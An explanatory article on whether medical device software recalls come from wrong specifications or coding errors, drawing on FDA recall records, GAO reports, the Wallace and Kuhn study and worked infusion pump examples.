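# Wrong requirements or faulty code: what software recalls of medical devices show

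## Specification, implementation and how a device recall works

A medical device recall is a firm's correction or removal of a product already on the market, because the product breaks the law or endangers health. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls and keeps a public record of them. A recall may concern packaging, worn parts or software. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, or 7.7%, to software failures.

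Software can fail a patient in two ways. The program may not do what its developers specified, as when a pump loses count of the drug it has delivered. Or it may do exactly what they specified, but the specification was wrong for the patient. Careful coding and heavy testing help with the first problem because they bring a program into line with its specification. They cannot fix a wrong specification, because a program that meets it will pass every test written from it.

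Nobody has settled how often each kind of failure happens, or which does more harm. In *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, a paper for the US National Academies, the computer scientist Kevin Fu argues that the problems behind adverse events are often present before anyone starts to implement the software. He illustrates this with six cases, one for each stage of engineering from requirements to maintenance. These can show that failures arise at every stage, but not in what proportions. Published estimates of the share due to requirements problems range from 4% of classified device recalls to 44% of incidents in another industry. The estimates differ partly because of how people define the terms and partly because of what information the records contain.

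### The two links

The most useful definitions come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed them in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave summarizes the message as being that only the environment matters for requirements.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the idea with a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with their floor. The computer that controls the lift can't detect the car's position directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor that comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. Once the motor is off, the car coasts up another 8 inches, so a program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch low, which is close enough. If the car coasted 12 inches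 instead, the same program would still meet its specification but would stop the car nearly four inches too high.

The lift has four ingredients, and so does any medical device that runs on software:

- The requirement, R, is the effect people want in the world (the car stops at the floor).
- The assumptions, D, are facts about the world that hold whatever the software does (the car coasts 8 inches).
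- The specification, S, states what the software must do, using only inputs it can sense and outputs it can control.
- The program, P, is the code running on its computer.

Two statements then have to hold:

P satisfies S

D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from D and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of D.) If both statements hold and the assumptions are true, the requirement is met. An implementation failure breaks the first link, because the program departs from its specification. A specification failure breaks the second, because an assumption is false, the specification demands too little even when the assumptions are true, or the developers misunderstood what people needed. The same device can have both kinds of failure.

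### A pump with a missing limit

Suppose an infusion pump delivers morphine after surgery. The doctor prescribes at most 4 mg in any hour and at most 20 mg in a day, and the requirement is that the patient never receives more than either limit. The pump has only a keypad, a clock and a motor, so it cannot detect how much morphine is in the patient's blood or what the doctor intended. Its developers therefore write this specification: whenever the pump has delivered 4 mg in the past 60 minutes, the motor must not turn. They include no daily limit because they assume that each patient has one infusion a day and that a nurse ends it within five hours. Five hours at 4 mg an hour makes 20 mg, so if those assumptions hold, a pump that meets the specification also meets the requirement.

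Now suppose that changing the battery erases the pump's memory. A patient receives 4 mg in the first 40 minutes, a nurse changes the battery, and the pump starts counting again from zero. It then delivers another 4 mg before the hour ends. The program did something the specification ruled out, so this is an implementation failure. A test that included a battery change would have caught it.

On another ward the night is busy and nobody ends the infusion. The pump runs for 12 hours and delivers 48 mg, more than twice the daily maximum, without exceeding 4 mg in any hour. The program met its specification throughout, but the assumption about nurses failed, and with it the second link. The firm could add a 20 mg limit to the specification and code it, or it could leave the software alone and try to make the assumption true with a new label that tells nurses to stop at five hours. Fu's advice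 on writing requirements fits this case closely. He prefers "stop delivery if dose exceeds patient's prescription" to a purely functional line about what happens when someone presses the start button.

The third case is harder to classify. A patient receives 4 mg in the ten minutes before two o'clock and another 4 mg in the ten minutes after, because the pump's counter resets to zero on the hour. The firm notifies hospitals that the software may allow delivery above the hourly limit and that an update is available. If the specification read "in any 60 minutes", the programmers violated it. If it read "in each clock hour", they followed it and the specification was wrong. If it read "4 mg per hour", even the firm may be unable to determine whether the specification or the code was at fault. A researcher who has only the notice cannot tell which of these happened, and knowing the fix would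 not help, since the same few lines of new code would fix the pump in every case.

Real pumps have failed in all of these ways. In one case that Fu describes, a buffer overflow (the program wrote more data than it had reserved memory for) shut a pump down, and the underdosed patient suffered brain death. This was presumably a coding error, since a specification is unlikely to call for an overflow. In another case, the screen for programming an implanted drug pump had ambiguous labels on its hours and minutes fields. A health professional set an interval of 20 minutes instead of 20 hours, the pump delivered the drug at 60 times the intended rate, and the patient died. As far as Fu's account shows, the software processed the entry correctly, and the designers were mistaken about how people would read the screen. Fu's key-bounce example is closer to the third case. A pump read key presses for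 20 mL as 200 mL because its software did not filter out the stray signals that a key can produce. Fu classifies this as a human factors problem. Whether it was a coding error or a gap in the specification depends on whether the specification required the pump to ignore such signals.

### Where detailed design belongs

Detailed design comes between the specification and the code. It consists of decisions about how the program will work internally, such as keeping the hourly total in a counter that resets on the hour. In Jackson's scheme, a specification may mention only events and states that the machine shares with the world, and the counter is private to the machine. Detailed design is therefore part of implementation, and a badly designed counter is an implementation failure even if the programmer followed the design document exactly.

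Many people draw the line between specification and implementation elsewhere. The FDA's guidance lists both the "software design specification" and the software requirements specification as documents that establish what developers must then verify. A reviewer using that list would find that the pump's code matched a specification, and would blame the specification. The FDA also concedes that its quality regulation does not make clear how a "requirement" differs from a "specification".

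The problem extends beyond one agency's vocabulary. In *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, Easterbrook (2004) criticizes the old rule that requirements state what a system does and design states how, because the "how" at one level becomes the "what" at the next. For example, when an architect decides to split the pump's software into a dosing module and a display module, the team that builds the dosing module has to take that design decision as given. Easterbrook prefers Jackson's boundary, but adds that nobody can fully separate problem from solution in practice, because people discover what they need partly by trying to build it.

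The choice of boundary between specification and implementation changes how even a famous accident is classified. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that killed patients with massive overdoses in the 1980s. Jackson cites it as a case of fairly straightforward programming errors. Fu lists it as a failure of requirements specification, and points to an FDA memo about an apparent lack of documentation on the software's specifications. Both can be right, since the machine could have had coding errors and no adequate specification to judge them against. Where no specification exists, the first link cannot be tested. The same difficulty arises with learned systems, because nobody writes out their behaviour rule by rule. The boundary also affects recall counts, because a study that groups design with requirements will report a larger specification share than one that groups design with code,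 even if both cover the same recalls.

### Verification and validation

Engineers call the checks on these two links verification and validation. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, while validation checks that the device meets its users' needs and its intended use, meaning the maker's statement of what the device is for, which patients it is used on and who uses it. For the morphine pump, verification might mean swapping the battery at minute 40 on a test bench and watching the motor. Validation might mean giving the pump to nurses on a simulated night ward with six other patients to look after, which would probably show that the five-hour assumption was wrong.

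Usage of these terms varies. Easterbrook divides verification and validation into two checks each. Verification covers whether the program satisfies the specification and whether the specification is enough to meet the requirement if the stated assumptions hold. Validation covers whether the developers found the right requirements and assumptions. Under his scheme, the calculation for the pump, five hours at 4 mg, is part of verification, and it passes. Only the question of what nurses actually do is part of validation.

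The FDA defines software validation as confirmation that specifications conform to user needs and intended uses, and that the software can consistently fulfil the requirements placed on it. Validation therefore also covers whether the software meets its requirements, and the agency counts testing, inspection and other verification work as part of the case that software is validated. So when a recall document gives "inadequate validation" as the cause, a reader cannot infer that the specification was at fault, because the firm may have tested too little.

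The same guidance contains a figure that people can easily misread. Of the 242 software recalls mentioned above, the FDA traced 192, or 79%, to defects that firms introduced when they changed the software after its first release. This tells us when the defect got in. It leaves open which link broke, because a revision can introduce a coding slip or carry out a bad new specification perfectly. (The guidance predates the quality rule that took effect in February 2026 and adopts an international standard, ISO 13485. The FDA regards the old and new requirements as substantially similar.)

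### From complaint to public record

Suppose the pump left running overnight puts a patient in intensive care. The hospital must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, and would have to report a death to the FDA as well. The manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries to which its device may have contributed, and about malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA publishes these adverse event reports in its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, along with voluntary reports from health professionals and patients.

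The firm then investigates. It has the specification, the code and its test records, and may have the pump itself, so someone could properly apply the two-link test at this stage. If the firm decides on a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health, it must report that to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the next steps. The firm draws up a strategy for whom to notify and how, and sends its notices. The FDA may recommend changes to the strategy but, according to its officials, cannot impose them on a recall that the firm began itself.

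Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of the 3,934 medical device recalls that GAO counted in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992. The first account of what went wrong therefore almost always comes from the manufacturer.

Next the FDA carries out a health hazard evaluation, which considers whether injuries have occurred and how serious the hazard is for the people exposed to it. It uses this evaluation to assign the recall a class. If it has classified a recall for essentially the same defect before, it may rely on that precedent. For the most serious recalls, the average time between the firm's first action and classification fell from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024. The most serious recalls that the FDA had terminated by the time of GAO's review took a median of 610 business days to close, well over two years. FDA officials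 told GAO that recalls can be long partly because finding and fixing the root cause sometimes takes time. A recall's public entry can therefore appear while the firm is still investigating the cause.

According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, the agency posts an entry when the firm acts, then updates it after the recall is classified and again after it is terminated. The entry gives the product, the firm's stated reason, the action, the class and a single root-cause code such as "software design". The firm keeps the specification and the code, and usually the test records too. Without these, readers usually can't tell the battery fault from the missing daily limit unless the firm's short reason shows the difference.

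Adverse event reports record different facts. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists fields including the type of event, the patient's outcome, the device problem, whether the manufacturer evaluated the device, and narratives from the reporter and the manufacturer. A good narrative can show whether the specification or the implementation was at fault. But no field records what the developers had specified, and the FDA redacts trade secrets before publication. The problem codes mostly describe symptoms. In reports that the FDA received between 29 April and 27 August 2026, "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times and "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" 156,996 times. Both codes could cover errors in either the specification or the implementation.

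The FDA announced in March 2026 that a new Adverse Event Monitoring System would replace MAUDE in May, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published in August, still drew on MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, expects the new system to offer device reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE shows only ten years. It notes that companies' reporting duties stay the same. Researchers may therefore get data covering more years, but no new information about causes.

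### Recall classes and harm

The FDA classifies recalls by risk. In Class I, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. GAO's example is a heart pump whose catheters were piercing the wall of the ventricle. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. Class III covers devices that are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a breathing circuit labelled with the wrong expiry date. (The FDA's classes for devices themselves run in the opposite order, with Class III the riskiest.) Of the recalls that GAO counted, 9% were Class I, 88% Class II and 3% Class III. The overnight morphine overdose would probably be Class I, and the battery fault might be too, because the class depends on the danger to patients, not on where the fault arose.

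A recall does not measure harm, because a firm can recall a device before anyone is hurt, and ideally does. The action may be a repair, a changed setting, a new label or just a letter, and it may cover one production lot or an entire product line. According to FDA training slides, routine servicing and "medical device enhancement" are not recalls, so if a firm fixes a weak specification in an update and treats the update as an enhancement, the fix does not appear in the recall record.

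A medical specialty can have many device recalls but few of the most serious kind, as GAO's figures show. Orthopaedic devices had 500 recalls in the five years, of which only 2 were Class I. Anaesthesiology devices, which include ventilators, had 261 recalls, of which 93 were Class I. The Class I figures count dangerous situations, not the number of people harmed in each.

Adverse event reports are more direct evidence of harm, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate. The FDA warns that events go unreported, that reports contain errors, that a report does not establish that the device caused the injury, and that nobody knows how often people use each device. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes research that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events, after the FDA allowed some companies to file incomplete,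 inaccurate or delayed information. GAO describes a maker of warming blankets that had not reported skin burns to the FDA, which learned of them only when an inspector visited.

An estimate of the harm from each kind of failure would have to match the injuries in adverse event reports with the causes in recall records. This is possible in principle because MAUDE has a field for the number of an associated recall, but the number appears only when the person filing the report has entered it.

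## Studies that read recall records by hand

A firm's stated reason for a recall can be more informative than the FDA's root-cause code. Some firms write only "software error", but others describe exactly which settings made an alarm fail. Researchers can read these reasons one at a time and judge what kind of fault caused each recall. They still have no specification to compare the program with, so their results depend heavily on how they classify unclear cases. The 4% figure for requirements faults comes from one such study, and a different rule for unclear cases could have made it many times larger.

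### Fifteen years of software recalls

Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001), analysed 383 software recalls made between 1983 and 1997. They did the work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and hoped to find lessons for software developers in other industries too. For each recall they had the FDA's recall number, the product's name, and descriptions of the problem and its cause, but they had no access to the manufacturers. Radiology devices accounted for 30% of the recalls, cardiology devices for 21% and diagnostic devices for 19%.

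None of these failures caused a death or a serious injury. Wallace and Kuhn add that they did not have enough information even to guess what would have happened if the devices had stayed in service. Their percentages are therefore shares of recalls and cannot be converted into shares of harm. A kind of fault that makes up 4% of these recalls could account for a much larger or much smaller share of deaths. Because the recalls involved no deaths, they cannot include the Therac-25, which killed patients during the same period.

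Wallace and Kuhn started from symptoms, meaning what people saw the device do. In 29% of the recalls a single function, such as one calculation, went wrong. In 22% the problem was in the device's physical behaviour, and in 19% it was in the output of some function. They then looked for the fault behind each symptom. The descriptions were often too thin for this, and they could identify a type of fault in only 342 of the 383 recalls. They sorted these into thirteen classes:

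| Fault class | Share of 342 recalls | Typical problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 43% | Wrong control logic; two conditions occurring at once; improper limits |
| Calculation | 24% | Wrongly coded constants; rounding errors; overflow |
| Change impact | 6% | An upgrade that breaks something that used to work |
| Data | 5% | Wrong units; invalid input |
| Requirements | 4% | Functions or exceptional conditions missing from the requirements specification |
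| Omission | 3% | A necessary function missing from the finished product; missing documentation |
| Quality assurance | 3% | A new version that nobody validated |
| Timing | 3% | Two processes out of step; an inaccurate clock |
| Other | 3% | Typing errors; memory problems; mistakes in translating requirements into code |
| Initialization | 2% | Starting values that the program fails to set or store |
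| Interface | 2% | Software that does not communicate properly with another device or program |
| Configuration management | 1% | A revision built from the wrong master copy |
| Fault tolerance | 1% | A wrong response to a power problem or an operator's mistake |

The problems in the requirements class are mostly clear specification failures. Wallace and Kuhn mention missing functions and conditions, as well as specifications that were wrong for how the product would work with other components. Programmers could have followed such a specification perfectly and still produced a faulty device.

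### How unclear cases became logic faults

Wallace and Kuhn illustrate their rule for unclear cases with a device that responds wrongly when two events reach their limits at the same moment. The developers may never have specified what should happen then, or they may have specified it but the design omitted it or the code implemented it incorrectly. Only a gap in the specification would count as a requirements fault, and the recall record rarely showed which mistake had occurred. Wallace and Kuhn therefore classified most of these cases as logic problems "at the point of failure", meaning where the program went wrong, regardless of where the mistake had started.

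Wallace and Kuhn had described the same data two years earlier in *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* (1999), where they wrote that the descriptions "usually did not go to the source of the problem". They also mentioned, without disputing it, a prevalent belief that most faults are errors in the requirements specification, so they do not seem to have regarded their 4% as evidence against that belief.

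Two of their examples of logic faults show how much the rule matters. One device lost power and defaulted to "off" when the power returned, which gave the operator false information. The programmers may have forgotten to restore the earlier state, or the specification may have required the device to start in the off state every time. In the other example, a patient monitor had two cartridges. When the second one detected an artifact (a spurious signal), the monitor could no longer sound an alarm below its set levels. Someone may well have asked for alarms to stay quiet during artifacts, to spare nurses false alarms, without considering the effect of a second cartridge, but the published sentence fits a coding error equally well.

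Wallace and Kuhn's rule keeps faults out of the requirements class if they might have begun in either the specification or the code. The morphine pump's hourly reset would probably have counted as a logic fault under this rule, even if the specification had called for it.

They acknowledge that logic, calculation and omission faults may all originate in the requirements specification. For calculations, they note that just checking whether the original algorithm was the right one can take significant effort and may need expertise from outside software engineering.

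The pattern was fairly stable over time. From 1985 on, except in 1995, logic faults made up 30% to 60% of each year's total and calculation faults roughly 15% to 30%. The yearly counts are small, though, and one would expect stable shares if the descriptions stayed equally vague and the same two people applied the same rule to them.

### From 4% to 74%

These percentages allow a rough calculation of how large the share of specification failures could be. If only the requirements class counts, the share is 4%, or about 14 of the 342 recalls. If every logic, calculation and omission fault also began in the specification, it is

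4% + 43% + 24% + 3% = 74%

or about 253 recalls. Wallace and Kuhn never add these classes together. The 74% is simple arithmetic on their published percentages, and nobody should cite it as their estimate.

The truth must lie below 74%, since some of the faults in the three added classes were obviously errors in the code. Wallace and Kuhn list pointer errors under logic, for instance, and wrongly coded constants under calculation. It helps to write f for the fraction of these three classes that really began in the specification. The total share of specification failures is then

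4% + 70% × f

The total is 11% if f is a tenth, about 22% if it is a quarter, and 39% if it is a half. To match the 44% that investigators found for incidents in another industry, f would have to be about 57%, and for most faults to be specification failures, about two thirds.

Wallace and Kuhn's advice on prevention gives a weak hint about f. For each class of fault, they list sample problems and methods that might have prevented them. They list a requirements review for only one of the seven sample calculation problems, a meaningless graph, and for none of the six sample logic problems. The remedies are mostly design reviews, code reviews and checks built into the program. This suggests that they thought of most of these faults as errors in design or code, which would put f well below a half. The hint is weak because they chose the remedies after sorting the faults, and from the same thin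 descriptions.

The range of 4% to 74% is slightly too narrow because it leaves out the 41 recalls that Wallace and Kuhn could not classify. If all of those were also specification failures, the top of the range would rise to 77% of the full 383. Some of the smaller classes may contain a few specification failures too. For example, Wallace and Kuhn describe firms, under configuration management, that chose software incompatible with their hardware, and say that this is also a problem of requirement specification.

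This range is wide enough that the study is compatible with quite different views of the problem. The 4% is a minimum, which matters when comparing it with Fu's view that the trouble often starts before implementation.

### Testing pairs of settings

Wallace and Kuhn also asked how much testing it would have taken to expose the faults before sale. They could answer this for 109 of the 342 recalls. The descriptions of the other 233 did not have enough detail.

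Many of the faults needed only one unusual condition. One device displayed an error message in place of an equipment alert when someone used it with old electrodes, so a single test with old electrodes would have exposed the problem. Other faults needed two conditions together. A ventilator could fail when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and it was delivering less than 2.2 litres a minute. Only three of the 109 needed more than two. The most complicated needed four: a pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time and the battery was charged. (Wallace and Kuhn say that tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 98% of the problems. The correct figure is 97%, since 106 of 109 needed at most two conditions.)

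This matters because nobody can test every combination of settings. A device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. Pairwise testing is a way round this. Testers choose a small set of tests in which every value of each input appears at least once with every value of every other input. A pump with three inputs, each with two values, has eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

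| Test | Dosing mode | Delivery | Battery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Body weight | Bolus | Charged |
| 2 | Body weight | Continuous | Low |
| 3 | Standard | Bolus | Low |
| 4 | Standard | Continuous | Charged |

One of the recalled pumps failed to update its middle display when it delivered a bolus (a single dose given all at once) in body-weight mode. Test 1 would trigger that fault. If the fault had occurred only when the battery was also low, none of the four tests would have triggered it.

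The savings grow quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs. If each input has 10 possible values, each pair has 100 combinations, for a total of 19,000. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 190 combinations. Covering all of them therefore takes at least 100 tests, and Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that needs 180. They thought this was practical for most of the devices in their study.

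Testing could have found 97% of the faults, but that doesn't mean they were errors in the code. Pairwise testing determines which inputs to try, but testers also need to know what the device should do in response. Testers who ran the morphine pump overnight and judged it against its specification, which has no daily limit, would pass it even after watching the overdose happen.

One recall in the study has the same difficulty. Users could set a carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit without any alarm sounding. Wallace and Kuhn say that a single test above the limit would have detected this fault, but that assumes the testers knew the device was supposed to sound an alarm. If the specification never mentioned one, a tester would have had no reason to record its absence as a failure.

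Testers also have to decide which conditions to vary. Dosing mode is a setting on the device, so they would naturally include it. The age of the electrodes depends on the hospital, and testers will include it only if someone realises that hospitals use old ones. Similarly, a tester would have to think of leaving a pump for 31 days or moving its clock forward. So good pairwise tests depend partly on the same knowledge of the world as a good specification.

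The 97% also may not hold for other recalls. A fault that one or two settings trigger is easier to reproduce and describe than one that needs five, so the 109 detailed descriptions may include a larger share of simple faults than the other recalls do.

### Errors in entering numbers

The number a person means to type into a device is a standard of correct behaviour that doesn't depend on the specification. This makes number entry useful for separating specification failures from coding errors.

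Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, report from their laboratory work that people enter about 3.5% of numbers wrong on conventional numeric keyboards without noticing. People notice many of their other slips and correct them with the delete key, but on many devices the correction itself goes wrong. For example, the software may ignore a second decimal point. A nurse who wants 2.5 types "2", accidentally presses the decimal point twice, presses delete once to remove the extra point, and types "5". But the device never stored the extra point, so the delete key removed the only one, and the number is now 25.

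This could easily happen without any coding error. "Ignore a second decimal point" and "delete removes the last character" are both reasonable rules, and a program could follow both exactly. The designers did not consider what a user would expect after pressing a key that the device ignored. Thimbleby and his co-authors point out that mathematically proving a program correct does not solve this, because designers cannot formalize a principle they are unaware of.

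They propose simulation as a remedy. A computer simulates a user who enters many numbers, makes random slips and tries to correct some of them. The designers can then compare the numbers the device records with the numbers the simulated user intended. In earlier work, the researchers counted how often a number came out wrong by a factor of ten. Unlike a test written from the specification, simulation can catch problems that the specification's writers did not anticipate. It also works on a finished product, so it can reveal coding errors, though it does not show whether the specification or the code caused a given wrong number. Its results depend on how realistic the simulated user's mistakes are.

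Number entry is also one of the few areas with an estimate of deaths. Thimbleby and colleagues cite an estimate that user programming errors on one model of hospital infusion pump contributed to between 65 and 667 US deaths a year. The estimate covers mistakes in entering and changing drug doses, including those a better design would not have prevented. Wallace and Kuhn, by contrast, found no deaths in their 383 recalls.

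These errors may be hard to find in recall records because the device's log may not show them. A log contains the key presses that the software registered, which may differ from the ones the user made. Thimbleby (2018), in *Inside Medical Software*, warns that a nurse could face prosecution over such a log, and describes a pump that turned a rate of 36 mL an hour into 366 because it counted one key press twice. An investigator who trusts the log will blame the user, and the hospital may never report a software problem.

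### Reading for flaws in the user interface

Researchers at the FDA and at universities in Portugal and Britain have used recall data (*User Interface Software Errors in Medical Devices*, 2019), adverse event reports and the devices themselves to look for interface flaws.

Silva, Masci and colleagues, in *A Use Error Taxonomy for Improving Human-Machine Interface Design in Medical Devices*, analysed 50 use-error reports from 2014 and 2015 in the FDA's MAUDE database. They used the reports to develop a list of 16 types of use error, with typical interface flaws that lead to each. Many of these flaws look like specification failures. One example is a screen that uses "mg" for micrograms when nurses have learned to read it as milligrams. Another is a pump whose infusion rate jumps from zero to the maximum if the user presses the down button once too often. A programmer might have caused that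 jump by accident, but a designer might also have intended the values to wrap around, as they do on many digital clocks.

Their most instructive example concerns fast typing. A nurse quickly enters 22.3, and the device registers 0.3 because the first two key presses came so close together that it discarded them as stray signals from key bounce. A designer would want the software to discard such signals to prevent a tenfold overdose, but this designer misjudged how fast an experienced nurse types. In the terms of the lift example, the assumption about the world is false. Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014) note that the opposite fault, where one press counts twice, may be caused by a defect in the code that handles signals from the keys, which would be an implementation failure.

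Even a good description can leave it unclear whether an interface recall came from wrong requirements or faulty code. In *Extending STPA to Improve the Analysis of User Interface Software*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues describe a diabetes app that its maker recalled in the US. The app reset the recommended insulin dose when users turned their phones from upright to sideways, and users could then give themselves an unsafe amount. The FDA put this recall in Class II. The dose clearly should not depend on how someone holds a phone, but the developers may have specified this and failed to achieve it, or they may never have thought about rotation.

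The same paper describes a fault that clearly lay in the design. The researchers checked the preliminary design documents of Gantry-2, an experimental radiotherapy system, against a list of common interface problems. Without needing to read any code, they found that a "patient not ready" alert would appear on the main console but not on the remote one, so an operator at the remote console might start treatment too early. A programmer who followed the documents would have built this fault into the machine.

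Examining devices directly can reveal many such problems. Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues (2014), in *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*, built mathematical models of nine commercial devices from six manufacturers and identified 30 design issues that could lead users into error. These findings don't show how common such issues are across the market or how many have hurt a patient, but they do suggest that the low share of requirements faults in recall records could partly reflect what people notice and report. For example, if a nurse blames herself for a wrong number, nobody may look for a flaw in the design.

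### Larger sets and more serious recalls

Later researchers have read more recalls, and more serious ones, but have mostly sorted them by which part of the device failed. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, began with 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011. They used 461 computer-related keywords to search the firms' stated reasons, then reviewed the remaining 4,200 recalls by hand. After adding 94 software recalls that the keywords had missed, they had 1,210 recalls due to computer failures. They attributed 778 of these to software and divided the rest among hardware, batteries, input and output parts such as sensors and speakers, and a category for unclear cases.

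In this scheme, a missing dose limit and a coding error would both count as software failures. The type of fix does not distinguish them either, because manufacturers issued a new version or a patch in 623 of the 778 software recalls.

The study is still useful here because it shows how much a share can change with the seriousness of the recalls. Software accounted for 64% of all the computer-related recalls but only 14 of the 42 in Class I, or 33%. Of the software recalls, 1.8% were Class I, compared with 6.5% of the other computer-related ones. Software's share was also lower when counted by device, at 19% of the 12 million affected. The share of specification failures could differ just as much between ordinary recalls and dangerous ones, and there is no obvious way to tell from Wallace and Kuhn's data whether it would be higher or lower among the dangerous ones.

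*A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* covers only the most serious recalls of one kind of device. It lists 72 direct causes, including 45 hardware failures, 17 software failures and 4 problems with the control interface. Symptoms of the software failures included unexpected shutdowns and communication errors. Because control interfaces have their own category, some specification failures may not count as software failures. The implanted pump with the ambiguous hours and minutes fields, which killed a patient, would probably be listed under the control interface, although software drew the screen and designers had specified it. A search for specification failures among only the 17 software causes would then miss it.

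### Sorting faults after the event

Wallace and Kuhn concluded from their own difficulties that engineers may be able to fit a fault into a published classification while they are finding and fixing it. If they don't, researchers will struggle to classify it later from their descriptions. More careful reading would help only a little, because a phrase like "software error" contains no further information.

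Reading records by hand can still establish a minimum number of specification failures. When a firm states that its specification left out a condition, a researcher can count that recall with some confidence, and Wallace and Kuhn's 4% is best understood as the share of such cases. A later study could improve on theirs by putting unclear faults in a separate class, which would show how many recalls were clearly specification failures, how many were clearly coding errors and how many could be either. The unclear group might well have been the largest in Wallace and Kuhn's data.

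The number of recalls has also made it harder to read the records by hand. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, published in 2025, covers 43,100 recalls, more than a hundred times as many as Wallace and Kuhn read. It uses the root-cause codes already in the FDA's database.

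## Regulators' cause codes in large recall databases

Researchers can use the FDA's root-cause codes to count causes across tens of thousands of recalls without reading any of them. Anyone can download the records, which cover every kind of device and more than twenty years. But the list has no code for a wrong requirement or for a coding error, and a bigger sample would not fix that. The codes are therefore better evidence of how often software is at fault than of how it fails.

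### Who assigns the codes

FDA assigns the root-cause codes for recalls, according to its *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014), which covers fiscal years 2003 to 2012. In a public recall record, the code appears as "FDA Determined Cause", next to the manufacturer's own reason for the recall. There are about forty codes, such as "process control", "labeling design" and "employee error".

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, by Wei-Pin Chen and colleagues, explains that the analysis and conclusion about a recall's cause come primarily from the manufacturer's quality system, and that the FDA checks whether the reasoning makes sense. For Class I recalls and significant Class II recalls, FDA staff consider inspecting the firm to determine the root cause. In other cases, the code may rest on the firm's account alone.

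The FDA can change a code until it terminates the recall, so many recent codes are provisional. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Impella CP Smart Assist* (2024) covers a pump that supports the left side of the heart. The manufacturer wrote that the pump might interact with a catheter used in coronary procedures, that the pump's instructions did not mention this, and that it would add the information. The FDA recorded the cause as "Under Investigation by firm". This may not have been a software problem, but it shows that counting codes can miss what the manufacturer's stated reason makes clear, in this case that the instructions did not allow for other equipment.

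GAO's *FDA Should Enhance Its Oversight of Recalls* (2011) reviewed recalls from 2005 to 2009. It found that the FDA had tracked root causes in its main recall system for only the last two of those years, and that staff had entered the cause inconsistently in many cases.

### Six codes for software

Chen and colleagues downloaded 43,100 recall records from openFDA, the FDA's public data platform. The records cover devices sold through the 510(k) route, in which a firm notifies the FDA before selling a device and argues that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most devices take this route. Pacemakers and other devices in the riskiest class generally need a stricter approval, so the data largely exclude them.

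Six of the 42 codes in the data mention software, and 3,715 records (9%) have one of them. The last two columns of this table contain invented examples, mostly about the morphine pump, of failures that could plausibly receive each code.

| Code | Records | Possible specification failure | Possible implementation failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software design | 3,103 | Nobody specified a daily limit | The pump loses its dose count when the battery is changed |
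| Software design change | 157 | An update adds a limit that is wrong for children | An update to the display corrupts the dose count |
| Software change control | 126 | The firm approves a new alarm rule without consulting nurses | The firm releases an update without repeating the battery test |
| Software design (manufacturing process) | 125 | The factory's test program has too loose a limit for motor speed | The factory's test program miscalculates motor speed |
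| Software manufacturing or software deployment | 111 | The installation plan assumes that all models have the same memory | The installer skips a file |
| Software in the use environment | 93 | The specification assumes that the hospital network never fails | The pump mishandles a network message that it should accept |

"Software design" accounts for 84% of these records. The FDA uses "design" to mean more than decisions about how a program works internally. In its validation guidance, the FDA places all device software under its design controls, which cover the stated requirements, the reviews and the verification of the finished program. A missing requirement and a mistyped constant can both be failures of software design in this sense.

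Chen and colleagues' figure of 9% also depends on what counts as one recall. The FDA keeps a separate record for each recalled product, so a recall of three pump models produces three records. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that 13,413 records from 2006 to 2011 came from 5,294 recalls, or about 2.5 records per recall. At that rate, 43,100 records would come from roughly 17,000 recalls.

Counting recalls instead of products seems to raise software's share. FDA counted 746 recalls with a software cause in fiscal years 2008 to 2012, or 15.1% of the total. Differences in years and device types may explain part of the gap, and so may recalls of physical parts that come in many sizes. The agency mentions one orthopaedic recall that covered 12 sizes of a device, which would count as 12 products but only one recall.

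### Software problems with other codes

Chen and colleagues also assembled a broader group of 9,639 records by searching for the word "software" in device names, product descriptions, stated reasons and some other fields. Only 39% of these records have a software cause code. Other common codes include "device design" (1,405 records), "other" (1,115), "nonconforming material or component" (775) and "under investigation by firm" (608). Another 82 records are coded "use error".

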